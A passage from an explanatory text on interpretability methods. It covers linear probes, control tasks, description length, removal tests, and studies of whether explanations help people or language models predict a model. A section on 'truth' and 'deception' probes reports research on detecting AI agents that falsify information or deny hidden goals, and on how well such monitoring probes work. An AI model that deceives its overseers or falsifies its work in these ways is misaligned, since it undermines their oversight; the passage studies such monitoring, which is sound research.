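probabilities = softmax(Wh + b)

Here h is the vector of activations, and W and b are the probe's parameters. Softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities that add up to 1. For a yes-or-no property, W reduces to a single vector w, and the probe predicts yes when w · h + b is above zero.

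Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced linear probes under that name and compared them to thermometers placed at many points in a network. They attached probes to ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, and trained each probe to predict the class. The probes' error fell from 99% at the input to 94% after the first block of layers and 31% after the last, with almost no increases along the way. Some of this fall may have occurred because later probes had more inputs. To save memory, Alain and Bengio reduced each channel of a layer to one number, which left three numbers at the input and 2,048 at the last block.

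The analyst usually shares a number, such as "90% accuracy at layer 6", or a curve of accuracy against depth. The analyst can also share the vector w, which researchers call a direction because the probe scores an application by how far its activations lie along w. Each comes with a label the researcher chose. The same procedure would look for a direction for applicants whose surnames start with a vowel, and the numbers alone would not show what the labels stood for.

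### Decoding a property and using it

Suppose the form records age, and a tiny network copies income, debt and age into a layer with three activations. It then computes

score = 0.1 × h₁ − 0.2 × h₂ + 0 × h₃

A probe with w = (0, 0, −1) and b = 30 picks out every applicant under 30. But the score gives age a weight of zero, so a 28-year-old and a 60-year-old with the same finances get the same decision. Readers could take the probe's perfect accuracy as support for any of three claims:

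- Age can be decoded, meaning that a classifier can recover it from the activations.
- The network represents age in a usable form, meaning that later layers could read it with a simple operation.
- The network uses age, meaning that its output would change if its representation of age changed.

In this network, age is decodable and usable but unused. A probe's accuracy directly supports only the claim about decoding.

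Alain and Bengio explain the difference between decodable and usable information by comparing a photograph of a lion with a printout of the image file's raw code. The printout contains at least as much information, but a person would recognize the danger in time only from the photograph. The layers of a network can't add information about the input, since each layer computes its activations from the previous one. If a linear probe's accuracy rises from layer to layer, the information is therefore becoming easier for a linear classifier to extract.

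A linear probe can also fail to find information that is present in the activations. Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, trained a small network built like a language model to do division in modular arithmetic, and replaced its usual linear output step with a nonlinear one. The network got about 95% of new problems right, while a linear probe on the same activations got about 20%. They argue that an ordinary language model is different because its linear output step forces it to arrange the information it outputs along consistent directions.

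A probe may also fail because the researcher chose the wrong property. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a network trained on moves in the board game Othello. Linear probes couldn't recover whether each square was empty, black or white, but they succeeded when other researchers tested whether a disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. Someone who saw only the first result might have concluded that the network had no simple representation of the board.

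### Control tasks

A probe's high accuracy can come from its own learning. Suppose the form names the applicant's employer, and the analyst trains two kinds of probe to recover whether the applicant works in the public sector. As a control, the analyst tosses a coin for each employer, labels all of that employer's staff "heads" or "tails", and trains the same two kinds of probe to predict those labels.

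| | Accuracy on public sector | Accuracy on coin tosses | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe A | 90% | 60% | 30 |
| Probe B | 90% | 88% | 2 |

The network has no information about the coin tosses, so Probe B must have learned them by recognising individual employers and memorising a label for each. It could have learned which employers are public in the same way. Probe A is much worse at memorising, so its 90% is better evidence that the network groups public employers together.

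In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) define selectivity as a probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on a control task. They probed ELMo, an early language model, for parts of speech, with 45 possible tags such as singular noun. For the control task, they gave each word a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared.

| Probe | Parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
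|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Small neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

These probes would seem interchangeable if we compared only their accuracies. Comparing selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse the ranking of two layers. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that individual words are easier to identify in the first layer, which helps a probe that memorises.

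Other researchers accept the need for a comparison but question the use of control tasks. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that random tags can make the task fairly trivial and very unlike natural language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that probes' accuracy on a control task was substantially lower with a randomly initialised model than with a trained one. The control score therefore depends on the activations as well as the probe's capacity to memorise, so one can't simply subtract it as the probe's own contribution.

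### Counting bits

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how much effort a probe needs to reach its accuracy. They imagine that Alice and Bob both have the activations, but only Alice has the labels, which she wants to send to Bob in as few bits as possible. If a probe gives the correct label a probability p, sending that label takes −log₂ p bits, which is 1 bit at a probability of 50% and 0.15 bits at 90%.

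Bob also needs the probe, and there are two ways to include its cost. Alice can send its parameters along with the labels. Or she can send the labels in blocks, with both of them training the same probe on everything sent so far and using it to encode the next block:

total bits = t₁ × log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(label | activations)

Alice sends the t₁ labels in the first block without a probe, using log₂ K bits for each, where K is the number of possible labels. The sum covers all later labels, and p comes from the probe trained on the earlier blocks. If the activations make the property obvious, the probe learns it from a few examples and the remaining labels take few bits to send.

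Voita and Titov repeated the part-of-speech experiment with a neural network probe. The table shows the version in which Alice sends the probe's parameters. Layer 0 represents each word before the model has taken its context into account.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Kilobits, real tags | Kilobits, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% | 96.3% | 163 | 267 |
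| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 85 | 470 |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 103 | 612 |

At layer 1, the accuracies differ by less than six points, but the random tags take more than five times as many bits to send. Sending either set of tags without a probe would take about 5,100 kilobits. The method with blocks gave similar results. When Voita and Titov varied the probe's size, the total number of bits changed much less than accuracy did.

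When probes for parts of speech are compared by description length, layer 1 does better than layer 2, but selectivity gives the opposite ranking. Two careful analysts could therefore recommend different layers, so anyone sharing a probe score should say which measure it uses. Neither measure shows whether the model uses the property being probed.

### Removing the property

To test whether a network uses a property, researchers change the activations and watch the output. In the tiny network, setting h₃ to zero for every applicant would erase age without changing any score. In a large network, a property may be spread over many directions. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) remove it by training a linear probe, deleting the directions the probe relies on, and training another probe on what remains. They repeat this until no linear probe does better than always guessing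 the most common label.

They applied this to BERT, a language model that predicts words from the text around them. In the main experiment, BERT could see the word it had to predict, so its accuracy started at about 94%. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Guessing the commonest label | Word prediction after removal | After removing random directions |
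|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, 12 types | 92% | 32% | 62% | 90% |
| Type of name, such as person or place | 94% | 86% | 83% | 93% |
| Start of a phrase | 85% | 59% | 94% | 94% |
| Grammatical relation | 76% | 11% | 7% | 12% |

Removing information about parts of speech did far more damage than removing random directions, so BERT's last step probably depends on it. A probe could also find the starts of phrases, but removing that information did no harm. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT might use phrase boundaries in earlier layers. But when they hid the word to be predicted, as in BERT's training, removing the boundary information lowered accuracy by about one percentage point.

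"Amnesic Probing" also concludes that grammatical relations matter for word prediction. The evidence is weaker here, because removing the information about these relations required deleting 738 of BERT's 768 directions, and deleting 738 random directions harmed prediction nearly as much.

Across the six properties studied, a probe's accuracy had almost no correlation (0.09) with the damage from removing that property. Six cases are too few to establish that accuracy and use are unrelated, but the result for phrase boundaries is enough to show that an accurate probe doesn't guarantee that the model uses the property.

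*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) reports a clearer example from small models that process sequences of brackets. Probes could recover how deeply the brackets were nested, a distance within the nesting, and which open bracket had to close next. Deleting the directions for depth and distance had almost no effect on performance, but performance collapsed when the researchers stopped the model from attending to the bracket that had to close next.

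A model can produce a wrong answer while its activations contain the right one. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a model had to pick a value from many candidates. When it picked wrongly, a probe on the last layer still recovered the correct value 74% of the time, compared with 2% for guessing.

### Why removal tests can mislead

A probe may find a direction that encodes a different property from the one it was trained to predict. Suppose the form has no age field, but younger applicants usually earn less. A probe for age will rely on the income activation and do better than chance. An analyst who deleted that direction would change many of the bank's decisions and wrongly conclude that the network had worked out people's ages. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) argues that this problem is hard to avoid. Even in a setting designed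 to favour learning only the intended property, the trained probe gave some weight to other features.

A good intervention should be complete, removing all trace of the property, and selective, leaving everything else alone. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) compared leading methods and found a tradeoff between completeness and selectivity in all of them. Changing the property to a different value was more complete and more reliable than deleting it. For the bank, changing the value would mean editing the activations of a 28-year-old to look like those of a 60-year-old.

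Editing activations can also put the network into a state that no real input would produce. Imagine that the bank's network has a leftover rule that approves any application with a negative debt activation, although no real form produces one. If deleting a direction pushed that activation below zero, the network would approve an application it had refused, and the analyst would attribute the change to the property instead of the leftover rule. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) shows that common interventions often push activations outside their natural range. This can be harmless, or it can activate hidden pathways like the leftover rule. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) points out that in a real network nobody knows in advance which interventions succeed for the right reason, so there are no known answers for testing a method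 that tries to identify them.

Despite these objections, removal tests give more evidence that a model uses a property than a probe's accuracy alone does. But the objections are a reason to change the input instead where possible, for example by typing another age into the form. Interventions on activations are most needed for properties that nobody can type in, such as whether a model represents a statement as true.

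### A probe for planted mistakes

Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, tested whether a probe could detect that a language model was working from a wrong earlier answer. They generated 500 arithmetic problems of two to four steps and made versions in which one earlier answer was wrong, for example one too high, ten times too large or in the wrong unit. This gave 1,400 worked problems, which they used with four small language models, one of them in two modes.

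They report results as AUROC, the chance that the probe gives a higher score to a randomly chosen positive case than to a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| What the probe had to do | AUROC across the five set-ups |
|---|---|
| Detect a planted mistake | 0.985 to 0.997 |
| Detect a type of mistake left out of its training | above 0.91 in every case |
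| Predict whether the mistake would spoil the final answer | 0.47 to 0.53 |

The probe's transfer to new types of mistake suggests that it learned more than the surface signs of each type. But its score predicted which final answers would be wrong no better than chance, so someone who saw only the first row might wrongly expect to know when the model would fail.

The figures for final answers are probably imprecise. In their ordinary mode, the models solved less than a third of the problems even without a planted mistake, so there were few right answers that a mistake could change. The researchers also tried having the model redo the corrupted step whenever the probe flagged a mistake. The share of corrupted problems flagged fell from at least 96% to between 32% and 39%, but accuracy did not improve to match. Goel and colleagues say they claim "decodability, not causation", but their title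 describes the models as "knowing" about the mistakes, which a probe's score cannot establish.

### Labels such as "truth" and "deception"

A word like "knowing" brings in assumptions that the activations may not support. *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) points out that a probe trained to separate two sets of texts will use anything that separates them. The researcher names the probe after the difference they had in mind, but the sets may also differ in other ways.

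In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained probes to distinguish deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning in a language model, and the probes were 100% accurate. However, each type of reasoning came from a different set of test questions with its own format. When the researchers statistically removed the effects of question source, number of answer options and response length, accuracy fell to chance. Because each source matched exactly one type of reasoning, this correction would also have removed any real signal of reasoning. The model might still represent types of reasoning, but the probes' original accuracy is no evidence that it does.

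*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares published probes for truth with classifiers given only the wording of the statements. On most of the truth datasets, these classifiers scored close to chance, so the probes must have used something else in the activations.

How far that something deserves the name "truth" depends on whether it carries over to new kinds of statement. The evidence is mixed:

- In a small language model, *Rift* (2026) reports perfect transfer of a lie-detecting probe between questions about geography, science and history. The paper leaves transfer to other question formats for future work.
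- *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) describes probes trained on simple statements without the word "not". From layer 4, they were nearly perfect on such statements. But in layers 4 to 10 they got negated statements almost exactly backwards, with an AUROC near 0. Probes from middle layers handled both.
- On a larger model, *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that probes for five types of truth worked on one another's data. A probe trained on one special form of lying had an AUROC of only about 0.28 on those five types. Training on all the datasets together produced a probe that did well on every one.

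A direction that works on every available dataset is stronger evidence than one that works on only one, but it still might not track what the model believes. If every true statement in a probe's training data is also the answer the model's instructions prescribe, "true" and "prescribed" have identical labels, and the probe could learn either. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) examines probes trained on such data and cites an argument by Levinstein and Herrmann that existing lie-detection probes are unlikely to measure a model's beliefs.

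"Deception" is a stronger label, because it implies an intention to mislead. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for stronger evidence in research on misbehaving AI, tests published deception probes on text that only resembles deception. The model gave openly sarcastic answers, played a medieval peasant with false beliefs, or translated somebody else's deceptive sentence. The probes often wrongly flagged this text as deceptive. A reader told that "the deception probe fired" would probably assume that the model meant to mislead someone, even if it was only translating.

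*Telling FIBS* (2026) offers contrary evidence. Its probes were trained on false statements about material in the model's context, then detected false statements that models made about themselves, such as denying a hidden goal. The median AUROC across eight test models was about 0.91. A score based on the models' own reports did equally well, so the result supports the probes' label but doesn't show that a probe was necessary.

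Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, argue that deception is too varied for one probe. The pair of instructions used to create training examples accounted for 70.6% of the variation in their probes' performance. Choosing the best probe for each type of deception in hindsight raised AUROC by 0.108, while the best single probe raised it by 0.032. They recommend that an organisation first decide which kind of deception it is worried about. This would also help readers, since "a probe for concealed test failures" is a much more specific description than "a deception probe".

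### From a score to an alarm

A probe with a high AUROC can still miss most of the cases it is meant to detect. *AgentDecept* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.979 for a probe that detects when an AI agent falsifies something. Using the probe as an alarm requires choosing a threshold. At a threshold that gave false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, the probe caught 56.8% of the cases of falsification. When false alarms were limited to 1%, it caught only 18.9%. A group deciding whether to rely on the probe needs to know how many cases it misses at the threshold they would use.

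Google already uses probes as alarms. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes classifiers that detect requests for help with cyberattacks from the activations of Google's Gemini models. Running a probe takes very little extra computation because the model computes the activations anyway. Existing designs trained on short inputs did badly on long ones, so the researchers developed new designs that pick out the strongest signals in a long text. They also found that sending a probe's uncertain cases to a language model works better than using the probe alone. An alarm needs to sort requests correctly, so people can use it without agreeing on what the probe's direction means.

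### Would two analysts get the same result?

Two people who run the same trained probe on the same text will almost always get the same verdict, even if their computers round numbers differently. The rounding may depend on how many inputs the computers process at once and how many digits they keep. Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, tested the effect of these rounding differences with 768 probes on three language models. When the probes read the end of the prompt, only 0.076% of individual verdicts changed between set-ups.

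The share of verdicts that changed rose to 2.8% when the probes read the twentieth generated token, mostly because the text itself had changed. A tiny rounding difference can make the model choose a different word, and the two runs then continue differently. Where the text had diverged, 12.9% of verdicts changed, compared with 0.15% where it appeared to be the same. Analysts who want to compare verdicts on generated text should therefore save the text and run the probe on the saved copy.

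Khatri tested probes on only two fairly easy tasks, sorting film reviews and detecting spam, and trained each probe once, so the study doesn't show how much a verdict would change if a second analyst trained a new probe. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained from different random starting points varied a lot, particularly nonlinear ones. Random variation can change whether a result looks significant. When Braun tried to detect whether a model had seen test questions in training, one result had p = 0.0075, but p rose to 0.0745 once Braun accounted for how much a correction in the method varied between random splits of the data.

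Agreement is much worse when analysts use a probe to say *where* a property is. A sparse probe uses as few neurons as possible, and researchers sometimes present the neurons it selects as the location of a behaviour. Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, checked this for neurons that supposedly signal a made-up answer. For one model and three sets of questions, sparse probes selected between 4 and 10 of 348,160 neurons. The cause of trouble is the same as in LIME, where the lasso has to choose between nearly tied features:

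- Of the 22 selected neurons, 19 had a correlation above 0.7 in size with some neuron that the probe had not selected.
- When the researchers resampled the training data and repeated the selection, the average overlap between two selections was 0.45 to 0.69, where 1 means identical sets.
- A probe that spreads its weight over many neurons ranked them so differently that at most a quarter of the selected neurons were among its top ones.

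The sparse probes still detected made-up answers, with an AUROC from 0.63 to 0.97 depending on the questions. Switching off the selected neurons had a small effect on accuracy on the one set of questions tested with this model. So two analysts could produce different lists of "hallucination neurons", each with some predictive value, and argue over a difference that came from resampling.

### How people read probe results

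There is little direct evidence on whether several people draw the same conclusion from a probe score. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024) uses linear probes to show people a chatbot's internal model of its user. The paper notes that two earlier proposals for such displays had not tested how users would react, but users' reactions are a separate question from whether they draw the same conclusion. The experiment with captioned photographs of taxis doesn't help either, because it tested people on saliency maps and not on the concept scores that the same researchers proposed.

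Readers seem to infer more from a probe's score than it shows, though the evidence is indirect. Elazar and colleagues wrote their paper partly to correct the inference that a model uses whatever a probe can decode, and the people most likely to draw that inference from a research paper are other specialists. Loan officers would have even less reason to distinguish what a probe can decode from what the model uses. If told that a probe recovers age with 90% accuracy, one officer might conclude that the bank discriminates by age, while another might take the figure as a routine fact about the data. A researcher could test how people interpret a probe score by showing it to them with or without the results of a control task and a removal test, then asking them to predict what the model would do if only the applicant's age changed.

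## Which kind of explanation best helps a reader predict a model?

Researchers can compare explanations as different as a coloured form and a list of past loans by testing how well readers predict the model after seeing each one. No kind of explanation has done best in every test. The results depend heavily on the test's design and on whether the readers are people or language models.

### How to run the test

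Whether readers predict outputs for new inputs (forward simulation) or for an altered version of an input they have seen (counterfactual simulation), the measure is the gain: accuracy with the explanation minus accuracy without it. If loan officers predict 60% of decisions correctly without an explanation and 70% with one, the gain is 10 points. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, divide this by the largest gain that was possible:

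normalised gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

These officers gained 0.10 out of a possible 0.40, or 25%. Officers who improve from 90% to 95% gain only 5 points, but that is half of the 10 points they could have gained.

A careless test can show a gain even if readers have learned nothing about the model. As well as testing readers before and after they saw explanations, and including as many wrong outputs as right ones, Hase and Bansal used three other controls:

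- Readers never predict the output for an input whose explanation they have seen. A LIME explanation, for example, can include the predicted output, so readers could simply copy it.
- In the counterfactual test, half of the altered inputs keep the original output, so simply repeating that output earns only 50%.
- Readers must answer every question. If they could skip some, an explanation that applied to very few inputs would look excellent.

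### What helped people

Hase and Bansal's 32 undergraduates predicted the outputs of neural networks on two tasks. One was to judge whether a sentence from a film review was positive, and the other was to judge from census records whether someone earned more than $50,000. The study compared five kinds of explanation:

- LIME gave weights for five features.
- An anchor gave a rule, such as a word whose presence almost guarantees the prediction.
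- A decision-boundary explanation gave a counterfactual example and the edits leading to it, one at a time.
- A prototype explanation gave the most similar case from a set of typical ones, with the features that mattered most to the match.
- A composite explanation combined the other four.

The table shows the gains in percentage points. Each task's column combines results from both tests, and each test's column combines results from both tasks.

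| Explanation | Film reviews | Census records | Forward simulation | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | +11.3 | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchor | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | +9.5 |
| Composite | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Of these gains, only LIME's on census records and the prototypes' in counterfactual simulation were statistically significant. Even these are uncertain, because with twenty comparisons we would expect about one to pass the usual threshold by chance. The margins of error were around 8 to 13 points, so the other explanations may also have helped. The prototypes came from a separate network that classifies each input by its nearest prototype, so their success doesn't show that similar examples would help people predict an ordinary network.

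In one of the failures, the network had rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive. The anchor for this sentence was "bittersweet", which means the output is almost always positive when that word is present. An edit replaced "bittersweet" with "teary" and changed two other words, and the output became negative. Readers could not learn from the anchor what would happen without "bittersweet", and only 7 of their 13 predictions were right.

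Later studies with people haven't settled which kind of explanation helps most. For example, Röber and colleagues found no significant difference between SHAP scores, two kinds of counterfactual and no explanation when people predicted an AI's house price estimates.

### Language models as readers

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so researchers increasingly use a language model as the reader. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* uses this method to compare feature attributions with models' own explanations. Three open models, each with seven or eight billion parameters, answered questions about Wikipedia passages or replied that a passage didn't contain the answer. The researchers made 1,204 pairs of questions, each pair about one passage. The reader, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, saw a model's answer to the first question and predicted its answer to the second, both with and without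 an explanation of the first answer.

The table shows the gains in exact-match accuracy, the percentage of predictions that exactly matched the model's answer. The researchers also tried a second reader, DeepSeek-R1, on Llama, one of the three models.

| Explanation | GPT-5-mini, all three models | GPT-5-mini, Llama | DeepSeek-R1, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most influential sentence | +9.9 to +16.9 | +16.9 | +3.9 |
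| That sentence and its most influential word | +8.1 to +8.9 | +8.9 | +3.9 |
| Most influential word alone | −1.1 to +0.6 | −0.3 | −0.1 |
| Attribution rewritten as fluent prose | +1.7 to +2.4 | +1.7 | +0.6 |
| Model's justification, written after its answer | +2.8 to +4.5 | +3.2 | +1.6 |
| Model's step-by-step reasoning, written before its answer | +18.4 to +24.0 | +24.0 | +17.9 |

Step-by-step reasoning helped both readers most, but it is unclear whether they learned about the model or about the passage. According to the paper's description of the method, the reader sees the passage, but the prompts in the appendix have no place for it. A reader without the passage would benefit from any explanation that quoted it. When GPT-5-mini was predicting Llama, even a randomly chosen sentence raised its accuracy by about 4.5 points. The most influential sentence raised it much more, so the attribution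 was informative too.

Missing facts might also explain why the rewritten attributions did so badly. One question asked who had patented an engine in 1805, and the most influential sentence also mentioned an invention from 1804. The rewritten version was more fluent but left out the 1804 invention, which a reader might have needed for the second question.

Step-by-step reasoning can nearly reveal the answer. In one case, the second question asked when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded. Without an explanation, GPT-5-mini predicted that the model would answer 1890. The model's reasoning about the first question included the point that the passage mentions only an Office of Western Medicine. With that reasoning, GPT-5-mini correctly predicted that the model would give no answer.

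The researchers tested how much of the gain was specific to one model by giving GPT-5-mini one model's reasoning and asking it to predict another model's answers. Llama's own reasoning had raised the accuracy of predictions about Llama by 24.0 points. Reasoning from the other two models, Mistral and Qwen, raised it by 19.0 and 22.8 points. Across all six pairings, another model's reasoning produced 79% to 98% of the gain from the model's own reasoning. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from information about the passage and the questions, and a smaller part from information specific to the model.

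In another test, the researchers trained a small model to imitate the larger ones. They gave it the passage, and training it on sentence or word attributions as well as answers changed its accuracy by at most one point. The test is of a different kind, but the result fits the suspicion that GPT-5-mini gained partly from seeing text it otherwise lacked.

Mayne and colleagues asked 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, to make predictions from short descriptions, such as whether a patient had heart disease. Five language models, some of them also among the 18, then predicted each model's answer for a case that differed from the first in one or two features. The researchers gave these five models both descriptions in full, with or without an explanation, which avoided the problem of a missing passage. The 18 models' explanations of their own answers raised prediction accuracy by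 3.8 to 10.8 points, a normalised gain of 11% to 37%.

They also replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer, such as Claude 4.5 instead of GPT-5. Averaged by family, the normalised gain was 30% to 36% with a model's own explanation and 28% to 33% with the substitute. The models' own explanations did better in all five families, so they contain some information specific to the model. The substitutes may have worked well because two models that diagnose heart disease in the same patient often rely on the same symptoms, which would make an explanation of one partly true of the other. This overlap is enough to improve predictions, but it would not help people who want to know how two models differ.

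Explanations that improve predictions on average can also fail badly in individual cases. In about 6% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, all five readers made the wrong prediction after seeing the explanation. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. Readers who accepted the stated principle would all have wrongly predicted that it would continue.

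### Can a language model stand in for people?

Before their Wikipedia experiment, Hong and Roth tested both kinds of reader in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026). They asked 28 volunteers to predict GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions after seeing its answer to a related question, first without and then with its explanation. The explanations made the volunteers much more confident, raising their average rating from 3.2 to 4.4 out of 5. But their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%, a difference that could easily be chance with about 700 predictions in each phase.

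People did worst on questions that changed a condition, where their accuracy was 36% without explanations and 40% with them. For example, GPT-4 had answered that Oscar statuettes couldn't replace the pins in a bowling alley because they have the wrong shape and weight, they serve a different purpose, and the game would damage them. People then had to predict its answer if the statuettes had the size, shape and weight of pins. The explanation didn't show which of these reasons was decisive, so it supported either prediction.

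Language models appeared to gain far more from explanations. Across the explanations of three models, GPT-4.1 gained about 15 points on average and the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo gained about 31. Much of this gain came from the scoring. The volunteers had to answer every question, but the language models could decline, and declining counted as a wrong answer. In one set, GPT-3.5 Turbo answered 44% of the questions without explanations and 77% with them. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose only from 81% to 85%, but its overall accuracy rose from 36% to 66%. Hase and Bansal's rule that readers must answer every question would have prevented declined questions from inflating the gain.

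The language models' individual predictions also differed from people's, matching the volunteers' about 60% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Hong and Roth also found no advantage for step-by-step reasoning over justifications written afterwards. These questions drew on general knowledge, so there was no passage for the reasoning to quote. The large advantage in the Wikipedia experiment may therefore not apply to other tasks.

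A language model may also do the task itself instead of using the explanation. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* tested this with attributions, written rationales and concept explanations, which describe what a network computes in terms that people can recognise. The classifiers were wrong on half of the test cases, so a reader that always gave the correct answer would match them only 50% of the time. But readers given only the class names, with no examples or explanations, scored above 70% on several datasets, so they must have made many of the same mistakes as the classifiers.

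The content of an explanation made little difference because so much of the score came from other sources. In one task, the classifier sorted biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons. One concept explanation linked dentists to words such as "teeth", while another showed only that words such as "professor" counted against the dentist label. The reader averaged 71.2% with either explanation. Telling readers to simulate the classifier generally lowered their scores.

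Hiding the class names behind labels such as "Class 1" prevents this shortcut but creates another. The researchers invented a sham explanation that only revealed each class's real name. It contained no information about how the classifier makes decisions, but it beat every genuine concept explanation. They recommend including such a sham in any test with hidden names, using more cases that the classifier gets wrong, and choosing tasks that readers can't easily solve on their own.

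The readers in that study had at most 15 billion parameters and did not reason step by step. A stronger reader might make better use of an explanation, but it would also find it easier to do the task without one. For now, language models are probably most useful for screening explanations before a study with people. If an explanation helps a language model in a well-controlled test, it contains usable information, but people may not be able to extract it.

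### What readers add for themselves

Gains in accuracy also don't show whether readers know what an explanation can't tell them. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024) tested this with 200 people in the UK, most of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning. Participants saw four accurate explanations of models that predicted disease risk from measurements such as glucose and body mass index (BMI). For each explanation, they judged one statement that it settled and one that it didn't, answering "true", "false" or "cannot infer".

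| Explanation | Correct on the statement that it settled |
|---|---|
| Map of how the prediction changes with two features | 85% |
| Chart of each feature's overall importance | 68% |
| Counterfactual example | 53% |
| The complete model, as a formula or decision tree | 50% |

The complete model had the lowest score, although it contained the most information. On the statements that the explanations left open, people did best with counterfactuals, but only 39% correctly chose "cannot infer". "Cannot infer" was the right answer to four of the eight statements each person saw, but people chose it less than twice on average.

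One such statement was that a higher BMI and insulin level would raise the predicted risk. The importance chart didn't show whether this was true, because it showed how much the model relied on each feature but not whether a higher value raised or lowered the prediction. A chart for the loan model could likewise show that debt matters a lot without showing whether it helps or hurts. Among people shown the importance charts, those who drew an unsupported conclusion were significantly more confident than those who recognised that they couldn't tell.

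Xuan and colleagues conclude that explanations people understand easily are also easier to over-interpret. The evidence for this conclusion is weaker than the evidence for over-interpretation in general, because each kind of explanation needed its own statements, and some statements may have been harder than others.

A reader can also reach a true conclusion that the explanation doesn't support. Someone who knows that a high BMI is a risk factor for diabetes may correctly guess that the model treats it as one. A simulation test would count that guess as correct, although it came from the person's prior knowledge. Guessing this way would mislead them about a model that had learned something odd, and those are the models people most need explained. A better test would require a prediction for every question and also ask how confident the reader is, as Hong and Roth did with their volunteers.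 Confident mistakes would then show where people had read too much into an explanation.

### Is this a fair test for influence rankings and probes?

None of these experiments tested an influence ranking or a probe. Mayne and colleagues argue that a faithful explanation should help people predict the model's answers in similar cases, which is one reason to test rankings and probes too. If reading a ranking or a probe score doesn't change anyone's predictions, it is hard to say what readers have learned about the model's behaviour.

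These artifacts can sometimes pass such a test. In Koh and Liang's hospital experiment, the patients who most influenced the model's wrong prediction about one child were four other children, three of whom had returned to hospital. Someone who saw those four records could reasonably expect the model to make the same mistake about other children, and would often have been right.

One objection to judging these methods by how well they help readers predict a model is that researchers designed them to answer other questions. Suppose the ten past loans with the most influence on a refusal all contain typing errors in the debt field. This tells an auditor which records to correct, but probably doesn't help them predict the next decision. Similarly, a probe can recover age from the earlier network, although the network ignores age when making decisions. An officer who understands this result won't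 expect age to affect decisions, but may not have expected that before either, in which case the probe doesn't improve their predictions. An officer who takes the probe's accuracy as proof of age discrimination will predict worse than before, even though the probe's result is correct. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* accepts that simulatability is only one measure of an explanation's quality.

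A fairer test would match the prediction to the explanation. Readers of an influence ranking could predict whether the bank would still refuse the applicant if it corrected the ten records and retrained the model. Readers of a probe score could predict what would happen to a decision if someone removed the information about age from the network's activations. Comparison groups could see ten randomly chosen loans, or the score of a probe trained on coin tosses. The results would show whether people had understood each explanation.

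The ordinary test, whether an explanation improves predictions of the model, is still the right one for people who have to agree on what the model will do with the next application. A ranking that fails this test is of little use to them for that purpose, even if it helps the auditor.

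## Do groups reach a shared understanding by looking at the same explanation?

Most of the experiments so far tested people one at a time, so they don't show what a group would conclude. In Baer and colleagues' experiment with wavy lines, 14 of the 51 people with perfect heatmaps could describe the AI's rule. If we sorted those 51 people into random groups of three, about 63% of the groups would include someone who could describe it. All of those groups would end up with the right rule if that person always convinced the others. But if a group accepted a rule only when at least two members had already found it, about 18% of the groups would end up with the right one. The outcome depends on how people talk to one another. Discussion also can't correct a mistake that everyone makes, such as overrating longer words, as Schuff and colleagues' readers did.

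### One heatmap, two reasons

Suppose an image network that distinguishes huskies from wolves labels a photograph "husky", and the heatmap covers the dog's head and neck. Two colleagues agree that the map looks right and that the network is ready to use. One thinks the network recognises huskies by their faces. The other thinks it relies on the dog's collar, and considers this sensible because wolves don't wear collars.

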